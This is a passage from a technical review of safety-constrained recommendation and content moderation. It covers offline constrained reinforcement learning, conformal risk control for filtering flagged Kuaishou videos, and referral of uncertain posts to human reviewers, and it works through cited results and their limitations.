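Stricter limits lowered the failure rate and slowed the growth of reward. Failures still occurred with an allowed rate of zero, because the critic starts with little information and learns what causes failures only from examples of them. The failure rate fell below the limit after about 500 episodes. A platform trained the same way would learn from harm to real users during those first episodes.

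Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the probability of failure after each update. The bound is the allowed failure rate plus the sampling error and a term for how much the policy has changed, minus a multiple of the critic's overestimate. The policy-change term grows with 1/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99, with a limit on policy change of 0.01 and a largest expected effect on risk of 0.01, that term alone is about 14. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if the policy changes very little at each update or the overestimate is large. The measured failure rates are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

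New experience could expose that critic's overestimates. *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) argues that reversing CQL's sign is a mistake when only logs are available. The reversed loss raises the predicted cost of every action that the policy favours, including safe actions that the log covers well. The paper's method, CPQ, first trains a separate network to compress and reconstruct logged actions. CPQ treats an action as unfamiliar if this network encodes it unusually, and raises the predicted cost of only those actions, aiming for one and a half times the limit.

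CPQ then uses the raised cost to exclude actions. An action whose predicted cost exceeds the limit contributes zero future reward, and the policy maximises reward over the remaining actions. Xu and colleagues first tried the more familiar objective of reward minus λ times cost, but it did not work well with the distorted costs. A ranking score would have the same problem. Once training has pushed a video's predicted harm above the limit to mark the video as unfamiliar, the estimate is no longer a harm rate, and multiplying it by λ is meaningless. The system can still use the estimate to decide which videos to leave out. Counting an excluded action as zero is pessimistic only if rewards are never negative, which holds in CPQ's setting but not for a score that already subtracts harm.

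The experiments used three simulated walking and running robots, with a limit on total torque to spare the motors. Each log held two million steps, half from a safe policy with low reward and half from an unsafe one with high reward. CPQ got more reward than the competing methods and stayed within the limit. On some runs, its total torque was well below the limit because the detector had mistakenly flagged familiar actions, which suggests that the policy missed reward it could have had.

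### Results on a larger benchmark

A test with three robots and one kind of cost is narrow. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reran CPQ and seven other methods on 38 tasks from DSRL, the usual benchmark for safe learning from logs. Of these tasks, 21 come from Safety-Gymnasium, where robots navigate around hazards or move under a speed limit, eight from Bullet-Safety-Gym, and nine from MetaDrive, a driving simulator. They averaged each result over 20 episodes and three training runs. In the table, a cost above 1 is over the limit, and rewards run from 0 for the lowest on record to 1 for the highest.

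| Method | Tasks over the limit | Safety-Gymnasium reward / cost | Bullet-Safety-Gym reward / cost | MetaDrive reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lag | 23 | 0.40 / 6.70 | 0.60 / 1.54 | 0.29 / 0.64 |
| CPQ | 11 | 0.24 / 3.45 | 0.39 / 0.29 | −0.05 / 0.10 |
| BC-Safe | 1 | 0.36 / 0.74 | 0.58 / 0.44 | 0.36 / 0.13 |
| QPT | 0 | 0.42 / 0.69 | 0.62 / 0.60 | 0.71 / 0.84 |

BCQ-Lag stays close to the logged behaviour and adjusts the weight on cost during training, but does not raise the cost of unfamiliar actions. It exceeded the cost limit on twice as many tasks as CPQ did, but the two methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pessimism. CPQ was also too cautious on some tasks and not cautious enough on others. On the driving tasks it kept costs to a tenth of the limit but earned less than the worst reward on record, while on one navigation task its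 cost was more than 12 times the limit.

BC-Safe copies the logged episodes that stayed within the cost limit, without modelling cost. It achieved higher reward than CPQ in every group and exceeded the limit on only one task. A platform could similarly train only on sessions without reports, but if one view in 1,000 leads to a report, this filter would remove only 2 percent of 20-video sessions. Even a session made up of videos with a 1 percent report rate would have an 82 percent chance of passing. Copying safe episodes works when we can tell from a single episode whether the behaviour was safe, which we can't do when harms are rare.

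In QPT, Hu and colleagues' own method, a sequence model trained on the log proposes several actions. A cost model removes those it predicts would exceed the remaining budget, and the system takes whichever of the rest has the highest predicted reward. QPT trains two cost models and uses the lower of their predictions, a step Xu and colleagues had avoided because it tends to underestimate cost. QPT still stayed within the limit, perhaps because its training also rewards imitating the log, so it seldom proposes actions on which the cost models are badly wrong.

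The same study also shows how a cost penalty affects reward. Adding the penalty when training a policy for a hopping robot cut the cost from 0.65 to 0.22, but it also cut the reward from 0.54 to 0.15. On a driving task, it cut the cost from 0.94 to 0.14, and the reward rose slightly, from 0.40 to 0.43. The effect on reward therefore depends on whether the logged data contain actions that are both safe and rewarding, as they evidently did for the driving task.

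QPT's clean record should be discounted somewhat because, for each method, Hu and colleagues reported the configuration with the highest reward among those that met the limit in evaluation. Choosing a configuration on the same episodes used to report its results favours configurations that were lucky, which is another example of the optimizer's curse. On 13 of the 38 tasks, QPT's cost was between 0.90 and 0.99, close enough to the limit that QPT might exceed it on some of these tasks in fresh episodes.

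Other recent methods have not solved the problem. *DexDICE* (2026), which learns from ten high-reward and ten safe episodes along with the full log, met the limit on 31 of 38 tasks in a revised version of the benchmark. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is closer to the ensemble methods for recommenders. It trains four cost models and uses a worst-case combination of them, so predicted cost rises wherever they disagree. The paper presents this as a heuristic. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) tries to certify that a selection of training data is safe. When it can't, it reports the failure and returns a cautious selection.

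The benchmark's definition of safety is also a weak one for a platform to copy. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) notes that DSRL limits the average cost per episode, not the cost in every state. In *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), one navigation policy passes with an average cost of 0.79 and a reported spread of 2.10. If that spread is a standard deviation, some runs must have gone far over the limit of 1, since costs between 0 and 1 can't vary that much. A feed judged this way could pass while a small group of users bore most of the harm.

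### When the harm model leaves out the cause

All of these methods assume that the model describes how an action leads to harm and leaves only the amount of harm uncertain. Chee and colleagues studied a case where users find harmful items only off the platform. In this case, a model that treats users' tastes as fixed omits that mechanism. The harm penalty then never changes the ranking, because the objective p − λ(1 − p)q rises with the click probability p for every λ.

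A wider margin doesn't change it either. Replacing q, the chance that a user who looks elsewhere picks something harmful, with q + κσ gives

p · (1 + λ(q + κσ)) − λ(q + κσ)

which still rises with p, whatever the value of κ. The margin is the same for every recommendation because, in this model, q has nothing to do with what the platform recommends.

In reality, q may depend on what the platform recommends. Chee and colleagues' full model gives each user a vector of tastes and each film a vector of features, and the closer the two are, the more likely the user is to choose the film. After every choice, the user's tastes move part of the way towards the chosen film and part of the way back to where they began. If the platform's policy stays constant, the user's tastes settle at a point that depends on its recommendations. A film that is harmless in itself can draw a user's tastes towards harmful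 films, and so raise q.

Suppose film A has a click probability of 0.80 and film B 0.78, λ is 2, and a model with fixed tastes sets q to 0.20 for both. A scores 0.72 and B about 0.69. Adding a margin of 0.20 to q lowers the scores to 0.64 and about 0.60, so A's lead grows slightly. Now suppose that repeated viewing of A would raise q to 0.30, while repeated viewing of B would lower it to 0.15. With the same click probabilities, A scores 0.68 and B about 0.71. The platform should show B, but A would still score higher if the platform used the same q for both films, however large a margin it added.

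Updating the estimates often doesn't solve the problem. Chee and colleagues analysed a procedure that finds the best recommendations for current tastes, works out where tastes will settle, and repeats, much as a platform retrains its ranking model on fresh data. The procedure treats tastes as fixed within each round, so the ranking doesn't depend on λ, and the sequence of policies is the same however heavily the platform weighs harm. They prove that the result can fall short of the best policy by any amount.

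The alternative calculates how a small change in the policy would shift users' settled tastes, and takes that into account when improving the policy. The tests used 100 users and 100 films in each of five genres, with λ = 100. For science fiction, compared with a policy that assumed fixed tastes, it reduced the harm probability by about a third, from 0.054 to 0.037, and raised the click probability from 0.749 to 0.812. For fantasy, it did no better than the repeated procedure, and both had a harm probability of 0.034. The gains shrank when users held more firmly to their original tastes, because recommendations then had less influence on them.

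The user histories were real but the shifts in taste were simulated, so the sizes of these effects depend on the assumed model. The algebra holds regardless of that assumption, as long as the harm happens elsewhere and the ranking model treats the probability of harm as fixed.

A model that predicts long-run harm could in principle learn the missing link, because Q_c covers what happens after a recommendation as well as the recommendation itself. Its description of the user would have to include tastes, and its records would have to include the harm and run long enough for tastes to change. In Chee and colleagues' setting, the harm occurs off the platform, so the log would contain none. Training on such a log with a conservative loss would raise the predicted harm of unfamiliar films, while film A would still look safe because the platform has shown it many times with no recorded incidents.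 To find out that A is the riskier choice, the platform would need different data. For instance, it could randomly assign users to different recommendation policies for several months and later ask them what they watch elsewhere.

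## Removing or replacing risky videos with conformal risk control

Margins, penalties and conservative losses push a doubtful video down the ranking, but the system may still show it. Abstention withholds the video, so the system needs a cut-off for how much doubt is too much. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, set a limit on harm and then look for the cut-off that meets it. They measure harm by negative feedback from Kuaishou users, so their evidence bears directly on a harm term.

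### What Kuaishou users flag

De Toni and colleagues used a month of viewing records from KuaiRand, the dataset also used to test variance penalties. While watching a video, users could press "Do not recommend" or "Report", and about 29 percent of them did so at least once. The researchers kept only these 7,601 users, who had watched a median of 4,623 videos each but flagged very few.

| Share of watched videos that the user flagged | Share of users |
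|---|---|
| Under 0.1% | 60.1% |
| 0.1% to 0.3% | 25.1% |
| 0.3% to 1% | 10.9% |
| 1% or more | 3.9% |

Flagging takes several taps, and many people probably swipe to the next video instead. A missing flag is therefore weak evidence that a video was welcome. If users flag one in ten of the videos they don't want, a limit of 0.1 percent on flagged videos allows about 1 percent of all videos to be unwanted. Users may also press "Do not recommend" only because a video was dull.

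Watch time doesn't fill this gap, because flagged and unflagged videos have similar viewing patterns, with one peak near zero and another near the full length. De Toni and colleagues suggest that very short viewing could be an early sign of unwanted content, but 21 percent of all viewings have zero watch time, so a skip is weak evidence that a video is unwanted. Ranking videos by predicted watch time therefore won't keep flagged ones out by itself.

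### A cut-off with a guarantee

The filter uses a safety score for each video, such as the predicted chance that the user will not flag it. The system drops every video that scores below a cut-off t, ranks the rest by predicted watch time, and shows the top k.

To choose t, the platform sets aside n users' records for calibration. For each possible cut-off, it builds the list that each of these users would get and works out what share of the list the user flagged. The average of these shares is R̂(t). Conformal risk control then picks the lowest t for which

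(n · R̂(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

The added 1 stands for the next user, whom the rule treats as someone who will flag the whole list.

With 999 calibration users and a limit of 1 percent, the flagged shares may add up to at most 9, so R̂ must be no more than about 0.9 percent. For example, 180 users could each flag one video in a list of 20 if the other 819 flagged nothing. With a limit of 0.1 percent, the flagged shares must add up to zero. With fewer than 999 users, no cut-off can satisfy the rule at that limit, even if nobody flags anything, so the system must use the strictest one.

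The rule guarantees that the expected flagged share of a new user's list is no higher than the limit. To see why, suppose we also knew the new user's flags, and let t\* be the lowest cut-off at which the average flagged share over all n + 1 users is within the limit. The rule uses the highest possible flagged share for the new user, so the cut-off it picks is at least as strict as t\*. If a stricter cut-off never raises anyone's flagged share, the new user's share is no higher than it would be at t\*. If the n + 1 users are also exchangeable, meaning that the data would be equally likely in any order, the new user is equally likely to be any of them. Their expected share at t\* is therefore the average share, which is within the limit.

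This argument holds however poor the harm model is, and the method needs neither a standard deviation nor a caution coefficient κ. But with a bad model, the platform has to remove or replace more videos. Suppose users flag 1 percent of the videos in lists of 20, the limit is 0.5 percent, and the platform can swap any video for one that nobody flags. It has to swap one video in every ten lists if the harm model is perfect, but ten videos in every list if the scores are random.

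The calibration also accounts for the optimizer's curse. R̂ counts flags on the lists that the ranking picked, so if the ranking favours videos whose harm the model underestimates, R̂ goes up and the cut-off tightens. Data from 999 users can be enough for the whole catalogue because the guarantee covers only the average list, whereas bounding one video's report rate at 0.1 percent took about 3,000 views of that video.

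Because the guarantee covers only that average, a limit of 1 percent permits a system in which one user in 100 gets a list made up entirely of videos they would flag. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration samples, so an unlucky sample can produce a cut-off that is too loose. Exchangeability fails if new users differ from the calibration users or if tastes change, though De Toni and colleagues assume that tastes stay the same. The calibration data are also incomplete, because users could flag only the videos that the old system showed them.

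### Removal and replacement

An earlier method by Angelopoulos, Krauth and colleagues (2023) also controlled the share of poor items in a recommendation, by letting the length of the list vary. If a system removes items without replacing them, the list can end up empty. De Toni and colleagues illustrate this with four videos. D has a score of 5, while A, B and C each have a score of 1, and the system uses the same score for filtering and ranking. Suppose the user would flag only D, and the limit is 10 percent. As the cut-off rises, the filter removes A, B and C first. It removes D only when the cut-off passes 5, so the user loses three good videos because of one unwanted one.

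Their alternative fills the empty places with videos that the user has already watched and didn't flag. About 2.6 percent of viewings in the data were repeats, and users who hadn't flagged a video either time watched it for an average of 10.5 seconds the second time, compared with 2.7 seconds the first. Replacement keeps the list full but doesn't protect catalogue coverage. In the example, all four replacements would be old videos, even though three of the new ones were fine.

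De Toni and colleagues kept only videos that at least one user had watched twice, which left 5,657 users and 117,695 videos. They set aside the repeat viewings as a source of replacements and randomly split the rest into training (70 percent), calibration (15 percent) and test (15 percent) sets. They tested four existing recommendation models as the filter, one at a time, and used a separate model to rank the remaining videos by predicted watch time in lists with 20 places.

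The target is a percentage reduction in flagged videos rather than an absolute limit, so the amount of data required depends on the starting level. If users initially flagged 0.1 percent of recommended videos, halving that rate would set the limit at 0.05 percent, which requires at least 1,999 calibration users.

Both methods achieved at least the reduction requested, and removal usually exceeded it, but both made the lists worse on two standard measures. The first, nDCG, rewards a list for putting the most suitable videos near the top. It fell sharply under removal as the lists got shorter, and fell less under replacement. The second, recall, is the share of a user's relevant test videos that the list contains. It fell under both methods, partly because the researchers kept test videos out of the pool of replacements, so a replacement could never count as a hit. When they asked for a 100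 percent reduction, removal had to empty the lists, while replacement had to fill them entirely with old videos and sometimes ran out before reaching 20.

The choice of filter also affected how many videos had to be replaced. SiReN and SIGFormer had to replace more videos than LightGCL and GFormer to achieve the same reduction in unwanted videos, even though SiReN and SIGFormer learn from negative feedback as well as positive, while the other two ignore negative feedback. De Toni and colleagues think the flags were too sparse to learn from. Flags too rare to train a good harm model can still be enough to calibrate a cut-off, because calibration estimates a single average.

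### Replacements that are not safe

The method treats an old video as safe if the user hasn't flagged it. When De Toni and colleagues applied no further test, users' lists contained more flagged videos than the target allowed.

Repeat viewings may explain this. Users flagged about 0.11 percent of repeated videos on the second viewing after leaving them unflagged on the first. They had watched these videos for an average of only half a second the first time, and in at least three quarters of cases not at all, so the absence of a flag meant only that they had skipped the video. If a list contained only repeated videos that the user had not flagged before, we would still expect the user to flag about 0.11 percent of them, so even replacing every new video would not meet a limit of 0.1 percent.

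Requiring some watch time on the first viewing was enough to restore control. Requiring more than half the video's length, or more than all of it, also worked but left fewer replacements, so the lists became shorter, much as they did with removal.

This filter protects users from videos they would flag, which may not be the ones that harm them. Someone drawn to videos about extreme dieting might watch them to the end without flagging them, and those videos would then qualify as safe replacements. De Toni and colleagues mention other possible sources of replacements, including lists curated by the community and videos the user has liked or saved for later. A curated list would avoid this problem, as would referring doubtful replacements to human reviewers, but liked or saved videos could have the same problem.

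### When removal raises the flagged share

The proof of the guarantee works only if the flagged share never rises as the filter gets stricter. Removing items can raise this share, although De Toni and colleagues argue that it cannot. It rises in their own example if we again suppose that the user would flag only D.

| Cut-off t | Videos shown | Flagged share | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | D, A, B, C | 1/4 | 1 |
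| Above 1, up to 5 | D | 1 | 1 |
| Above 5 | none | 0 | 0 |

The number of flagged videos doesn't rise, but their share of the remaining videos can, because the filter removes the good ones first. Dividing the number flagged by the four available places instead would give 1/4, 1/4 and 0, which never rises.

That fix works here because the same score filters and ranks the videos. The experiment used separate scores, so a stricter cut-off can increase even the number of flagged videos. Suppose a list has one place, the highest-ranked video is harmless, and the user would flag the next one. If the harm model wrongly gives the harmless video the lower safety score, a stricter cut-off removes it and the flagged video takes its place.

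Replacement has a similar weakness. If the same score is used to filter and rank, and there are enough old videos that users never flag, the list stays full and the flagged share cannot rise. With separate scores, another new video, rather than an old one, may take a removed video's place. The paper's formal claim about replacement is about the whole pool of candidates, and this claim can also fail. Adding one old, unflagged video E to the four in the example makes the flagged share 1/5. Raising the cut-off above 1 then leaves only D and E, which raises the share to 1/2.

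*Conformal Risk Control* (2022), which introduced the method, proves that without this condition the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the limit. As an artificial example, suppose there are ten calibration users, a limit of 10 percent and 10,000 possible cut-offs. At each cut-off, each user's list is either entirely flagged or entirely clean, with equal probability and independently of everything else. The rule requires a cut-off at which all ten lists are clean. Any one cut-off has a 1 in 1,024 chance of meeting this requirement, so at least one of the 10,000 almost certainly will. This is the optimizer's curse again, applied to cut-offs instead of items, because the chosen cut-off looks safe only by chance. A new user's list at that cut-off still has a 50 percent chance of being entirely flagged.

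The standard correction replaces the flagged share at each cut-off with the highest share at that cut-off or any stricter one. The result, shown in the last column of the table, never rises as t increases. It is also never below the true share, so keeping it within the limit keeps the true share within the limit. But the correction can be very conservative. In the example, the full list of four has a flagged share of 25 percent, which is acceptable under a limit of 30 percent. Its corrected share is 100 percent, so a system calibrated on users like this one would show nothing. *Conformal Risk Control* therefore recommends the correction only when the loss is already close to satisfying the condition.

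De Toni and colleagues describe the correction in a footnote, where they attribute the problem to the order of the items in the list, not its shrinking length. The preprint's formula uses only cut-offs stricter than t, while the published version also includes t itself. This matters at a cut-off of exactly 5, where the list contains only D and the true share is 1. The preprint's formula uses only cut-offs above 5, where the list is empty, so it returns a share of 0.

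It is unclear from either version whether the experiments used the correction. Both define the measured risk as the plain share of the list shown, as does the follow-up by De Toni, Consonni and colleagues (2026), *With a Little Help From My Friends*. Anyone reusing the published code should therefore check whether it calibrates on the plain share, because the theorem covers that share only if it never rises. The filtered replacements and the removals met their targets on the Kuaishou data, which is good evidence that the problem was small there but doesn't guarantee the same on another platform.

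Two newer papers try to remove the condition. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces it with stability, which roughly means that adding one more user to the data barely affects the risk at the chosen cut-off. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) bounds how far the expected risk can exceed the limit. A platform could subtract such a bound from its limit before calibrating, and might then lose fewer videos than with the correction.

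### Frequent reporters and the shared cut-off

Every user gets the same cut-off, although users differ greatly in how often they flag videos. De Toni and colleagues compared users who flagged fewer than 0.1 percent of their videos with those who flagged more. For at least some targets, the users who flagged less got a larger reduction. The platform could have given them the same protection while removing or replacing fewer videos.

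De Toni and colleagues' follow-up works out how much of the limit a few heavy reporters can use up. If K of the n calibration users have an average flagged share of r at the chosen cut-off, the expected share for everyone else can be at most

limit − r · K / (n + 1)

Suppose there are 3,999 calibration users and the limit is 1 percent. If 40 of them flag half of what they see, they use up half a percentage point, and the filter has to keep everyone else at 0.5 percent or below. If the 40 flag everything, they use up the whole limit, and the filter has to remove or replace every video that any of the other users would flag.

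In simulations on the Kuaishou data, a coordinated group of about 40 users, 1 percent of the calibration set, lowered nDCG for other users by up to 20 percent. Up to 80 percent of the recommended videos were then repeats. The group couldn't suppress a particular category of video, because the calibration counts flags regardless of what they are for. Heavy reporters acting in good faith affect the calibration in the same way, so a platform can't solve the problem just by detecting manipulation.

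To address this, the follow-up calibrates a separate cut-off for each user on that user's own records. In the worst simulated case, this raised nDCG by 0.3 and recall by 0.4 compared with a shared cut-off, and reduced repeated videos by about 99 percent. Both versions stayed within the limit. On average, the system had to remove or replace only about 1.5 videos per list.

It is difficult to get enough data from one person. The median user's 4,623 videos make 231 lists of 20. Even if that user flagged nothing, the lowest limit the rule could certify would be 1/232, or 0.43 percent, while most users flag fewer than 0.1 percent of videos. Treating each video as a separate record would lower that limit to about 0.02 percent. But the user's records would then have to be exchangeable over time, which they are not if the user's tastes drift over the month. For new users, the follow-up suggests starting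 with a default tolerance or borrowing one from similar users.

### Using more of the same risk budget

A calibration rule can also be stricter than the risk limit requires. Qiao, Lin and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this excess strictness in *Efficient Conformal Calibration for Paired Recommendation Decisions*. In their setting, the platform has a current list for each user and a changed one that may have different videos, a different order or fewer items. The change may help on average but make some users worse off. The system shows the changed list with probability p and the current list otherwise, and they aim to make p as large as the risk limit allows.

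Each calibration user has a loss between 0 and 1, which measures how much worse the changed list would be for them and is zero if it would be no worse. The expected value of p times the loss must stay within the limit. A simple rule that achieves this is

p = A / (1 + sum of losses), capped at 1, where A = limit · (n + 1)

Qiao and colleagues' method, Averaged Conformal Risk Calibration (ACRC), treats each loss as the probability that an imaginary coin lands heads. It calculates A / (1 + number of heads) for every possible outcome, averages the results, and only then applies the cap.

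Their example has two calibration users, each with a loss of 0.5, and a limit of 0.4, so A is 1.2. The simple rule gives p = 1.2/2 = 0.6. With two coins, the chances of zero, one and two heads are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and the corresponding values are 1.2, 0.6 and 0.4, which average 0.7. An intermediate method caps the first value at 1 before averaging, which gives 0.65.

The higher probability still respects the limit. Suppose the new user also has a loss of 0.5. Whichever of the three is the new one, p is 0.7 and the expected loss is 0.35, which is below 0.4. For any set of losses, if each user in turn plays the new one, the products of loss and probability add up to at most

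A · (1 − (1 − l₁)(1 − l₂)⋯(1 − lₙ₊₁))

where l₁ to lₙ₊₁ are the users' losses. This is never more than A, so the average over the n + 1 users is never more than the limit.

Qiao and colleagues tested the method on six datasets, including KuaiRec and KuaiRand, with 200 calibration users each time. They measured a list's value by adding a point for each relevant item and subtracting one for each irrelevant item, giving less weight to items further down the list. They set one limit on losses in this value and another on losses in recall. Replacing the simple rule with ACRC, and changing nothing else, raised the average value by 0.0102, or about 6 percent. ACRC's average value was also 0.0083 higher than the intermediate method's. On Jester, a dataset the researchers held back until they had finalized the method, the gain over the simple rule was 0.0110.

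The gain came from taking more risk. The average loss in value rose 12 percent, from 0.0111 to 0.0125, against a limit of 0.02. The average loss in recall rose from 0.0045 to 0.0050, against a limit of 0.01. ACRC shows the changed lists more often, so it improves the average only if the changes are good.

These losses measure relevance, so the results apply to harm only by analogy. A platform could define the loss as the increase in the flagged share of a user's list. Whether ACRC would then help depends on how the flags are distributed across users. With 999 calibration users and a limit of 1 percent, A is 10. If ten users would flag every video in the changed list and the others would have no loss, both rules give p = 0.909, because all-or-nothing losses leave the coins nothing to average. If instead 200 users would each flag one extra video in 20, the losses still add up to 10, but ACRC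 raises p to 0.995.

Scattered single flags are the more likely pattern when reports are rare, so ACRC could well allow more changes on a real platform. In this example, however, ACRC would also raise the expected increase in the flagged share from about 0.91 percent to almost exactly 1 percent. A platform would then lose the unused part of its limit, which it may have counted on as a safety margin, perhaps because users flag only some of what harms them.

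## Content moderation that refers uncertain items to people

Kuaishou's filter had to drop or replace videos with uncertain predictions, although a human reviewer could have cleared many of them. In content moderation, which finds and removes posts that break a platform's rules, a classifier decides the posts on which it is confident and abstains on the rest, leaving them to human reviewers. Researchers call this selective prediction. These classifiers predict harm itself, so the evidence doesn't rely on an analogy between clicks and harm, though the labels record whether raters called a post toxic or unsafe, not whether it hurt anyone.

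### Error against decision coverage

Suppose we sort posts from the most to the least confident prediction and let the classifier decide a share c of them, starting at the top. Then c is the decision coverage, and the error rate on those posts is the selective risk:

risk(c) = wrong decisions among the posts the classifier decides / number of posts it decides

Plotting this for every c gives the curve of error against coverage. If confidence is unrelated to errors, the curve is flat, because referring posts at random removes right and wrong decisions in equal proportion. The better confidence ranks the errors, the faster error falls as coverage shrinks.

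*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured this for six general-purpose language models on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks. Half of the items were harmful. Confidence was the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer. The table shows four of the models. Its last column is calculated from the two before it and would be 50 percent if items were referred at random.

| Model | Error at full coverage | Error at 50% coverage | Share of all errors referred |
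|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% | 84% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% | 76% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 12.0% | 76% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 24.7% | 62% |

Halving coverage creates a lot of work for reviewers. With Gemma, they would read 500 of every 1,000 items, including 369 that the model had already classified correctly. The models are also well behind the strongest ones now available, and on a real platform far fewer than half of all posts are harmful.

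All six models were overconfident. Hu corrected this by fitting one number per model, a temperature, that pulls every probability towards one half. This cut the calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The curve did not change, because the items stayed in the same order. A platform that refers a fixed number of posts a day therefore needs only a good ranking, while one that weighs the consequences post by post also needs accurate probabilities.

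### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a post is harmful, M the cost of a missed harm, W the cost of a wrongful removal and R the cost of a review. Leaving the post up costs Mp on average, and removing it costs W(1 − p). If the reviewer is always right, a review costs R and nothing more. A referral is therefore worthwhile when R is below both of the other costs, which means

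R/M < p < 1 − R/W

This is Chow's rule, adapted to errors with unequal penalties. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a two-class version in which both kinds of error have a penalty of 1 and abstaining has a penalty of c, so the classifier abstains when p lies between c and 1 − c. If c is above one half, the classifier never abstains.

*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) uses penalties of 5 for a missed harm, 1 for a wrongful removal and 0.5 for a review. The rule then refers a post to a reviewer when p, the probability that the post is harmful, is between 0.1 and 0.5.

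| Probability of harm | Leave up | Remove | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.50 | Leave up |
| 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.50 | Review |
| 0.30 | 1.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | Review |
| 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Remove or review |
| 0.90 | 4.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | Remove |

A review helps most at p = 1/6, where leaving the post up and removing it both carry an expected penalty of 0.83. If the penalty for a review is higher than that, no post is worth referring. With the penalties used here, a post with even odds of being harmful gains nothing from a review, because the platform can remove it instead. This result depends on the low penalty for a wrongful removal. If W were 3, the upper end of the referral range would rise from 0.5 to 0.83.

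Reviewers also make mistakes. If they misjudge one in ten harmful posts and one in ten harmless ones, this adds 0.1 × (5p + 1 − p) to the expected penalty of a review, and the range of p in which referral is worthwhile shrinks from 0.10–0.50 to about 0.13–0.29.

The rule also assumes that p is accurate. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues found that the rule performs badly when the probability estimates contain large errors. Yadav found such errors in an audit of a commercial model. When the model gave a comment a 0.97 probability of being toxic, on average only 49 percent of human raters had called it toxic. With the costs above, a platform would remove a comment at 0.97 without human review but refer one at 0.49 to a person.

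Whether referral saves money also depends on how one counts the costs. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the moderation company Zefr, trained a second model to predict when a language model's verdict is wrong. Its inputs include the probabilities of the possible answers and the language model's stated confidence. They set the cost of a review at about 64 percent of the cost of an error. For gpt-4o-mini, on a set of text verdicts that included 150 errors, they report a cost of $38 when the second model decided what to refer, compared with $132 for referral by the best single confidence signal and $127 for never referring anything.

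The formula counts part of the saving twice. For each caught error, it adds the cost of a review and subtracts the cost of the error avoided, although the $127 for never referring already includes that error. The published scores imply that the second model referred 148 verdicts and caught 105 of the 150 errors. Adding up only the reviews and the missed errors gives about $118, which is 7 percent less than never referring, not 70 percent. The same calculation gives about $207 for the best single signal, which is more than never referring. The second model is clearly better at choosing what to refer, but at this price referral saves little money. On 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, the second model had a lower reported cost than all of the single signals for only six of nine language models.

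### The early study of uncertain comments

Moderation systems commonly send reviewers the posts with the highest predicted toxicity. In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) compared this with sending the posts with the least certain predictions. They trained classifiers on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, about 10 percent of which were toxic. They tested the classifiers on other Wikipedia comments and on a million comments from about 50 English-language news sites, where about 2.5 percent were toxic. Reviewers could read between 0.1 and 20 percent of the comments.

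The uncertainty measure was p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5. The same formula failed as a margin on a ranking score, because there the platform needs to know how far off an estimated harm rate may be. Aleatoric uncertainty is a good reason to refer a post, however, because the reviewer reads the individual post. Suppose 30 percent of comments with a certain insult are abusive and the others are jokes between friends. With enough data, a classifier can learn that rate exactly and still be unable to tell the two apart, while a reviewer who reads the whole thread often can.

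Kivlichan and colleagues defined review efficiency as the share of referred comments on which the classifier would have been wrong. It links the classifier's accuracy to that of the whole system:

combined accuracy = classifier accuracy + share reviewed × review efficiency

If the classifier is right on 92 percent of comments and reviewers read 5 percent, an efficiency of 40 percent raises the combined accuracy to 94 percent. An efficiency of 10 percent raises it only to 92.5 percent.

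Referring by uncertainty raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points. It also raised the combined system's AUROC, the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one, by about 0.01. This gain was small, but on the Wikipedia comments it was larger than the gain from any change of model, including switching from one network to an ensemble of ten. When reviewers could read a large share of the comments, referring by toxicity became more efficient, because the classifiers produced more false alarms than missed toxic comments. Even then, referring by uncertainty gave a higher combined AUROC.

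These reviewers were simulated and always agreed with the dataset's label, so the results are an upper bound on what real reviewers would achieve. Referral by uncertainty also misses confident errors, such as those that biased dialect labels produce. The measure p(1 − p) treats a missed harm and a wrongful removal as equally bad. Yadav tested the effect of unequal costs on 142,658 comments from the same news-site collection, mostly chosen to include many borderline cases. The score was the area under the curve of cost against coverage, where lower is better. Referring the comments whose corrected probability was nearest one half scored 0.554, slightly worse than the 0.546 for random referral. Referring those whose automatic decision had the highest expected cost scored 0.505.

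### Posts the model misreads and posts that divide people

A classifier may be unsure about a post because it interprets the text poorly. In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026), a moderation system classifies the same content in plain English and in code-mixed text, which switches between languages, and refers the post to a person if the two decisions differ. A bilingual reader would find the same message in both versions, so the uncertainty is epistemic, and training on more code-mixed posts can reduce it.

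Other posts divide people who understand them, such as a joke that uses a slur its targets have reclaimed. If 60 of 100 raters call the post abusive, asking 10,000 may show that the true share is 57 percent, but it won't make them agree. A model trained on all those ratings would predict the split more precisely, but that wouldn't settle whether the post is abusive. If the platform sends the post to a single reviewer, the decision depends on who is on duty. The platform can make such decisions consistent by writing a clearer rule, which requires a choice between values that more data can't settle.

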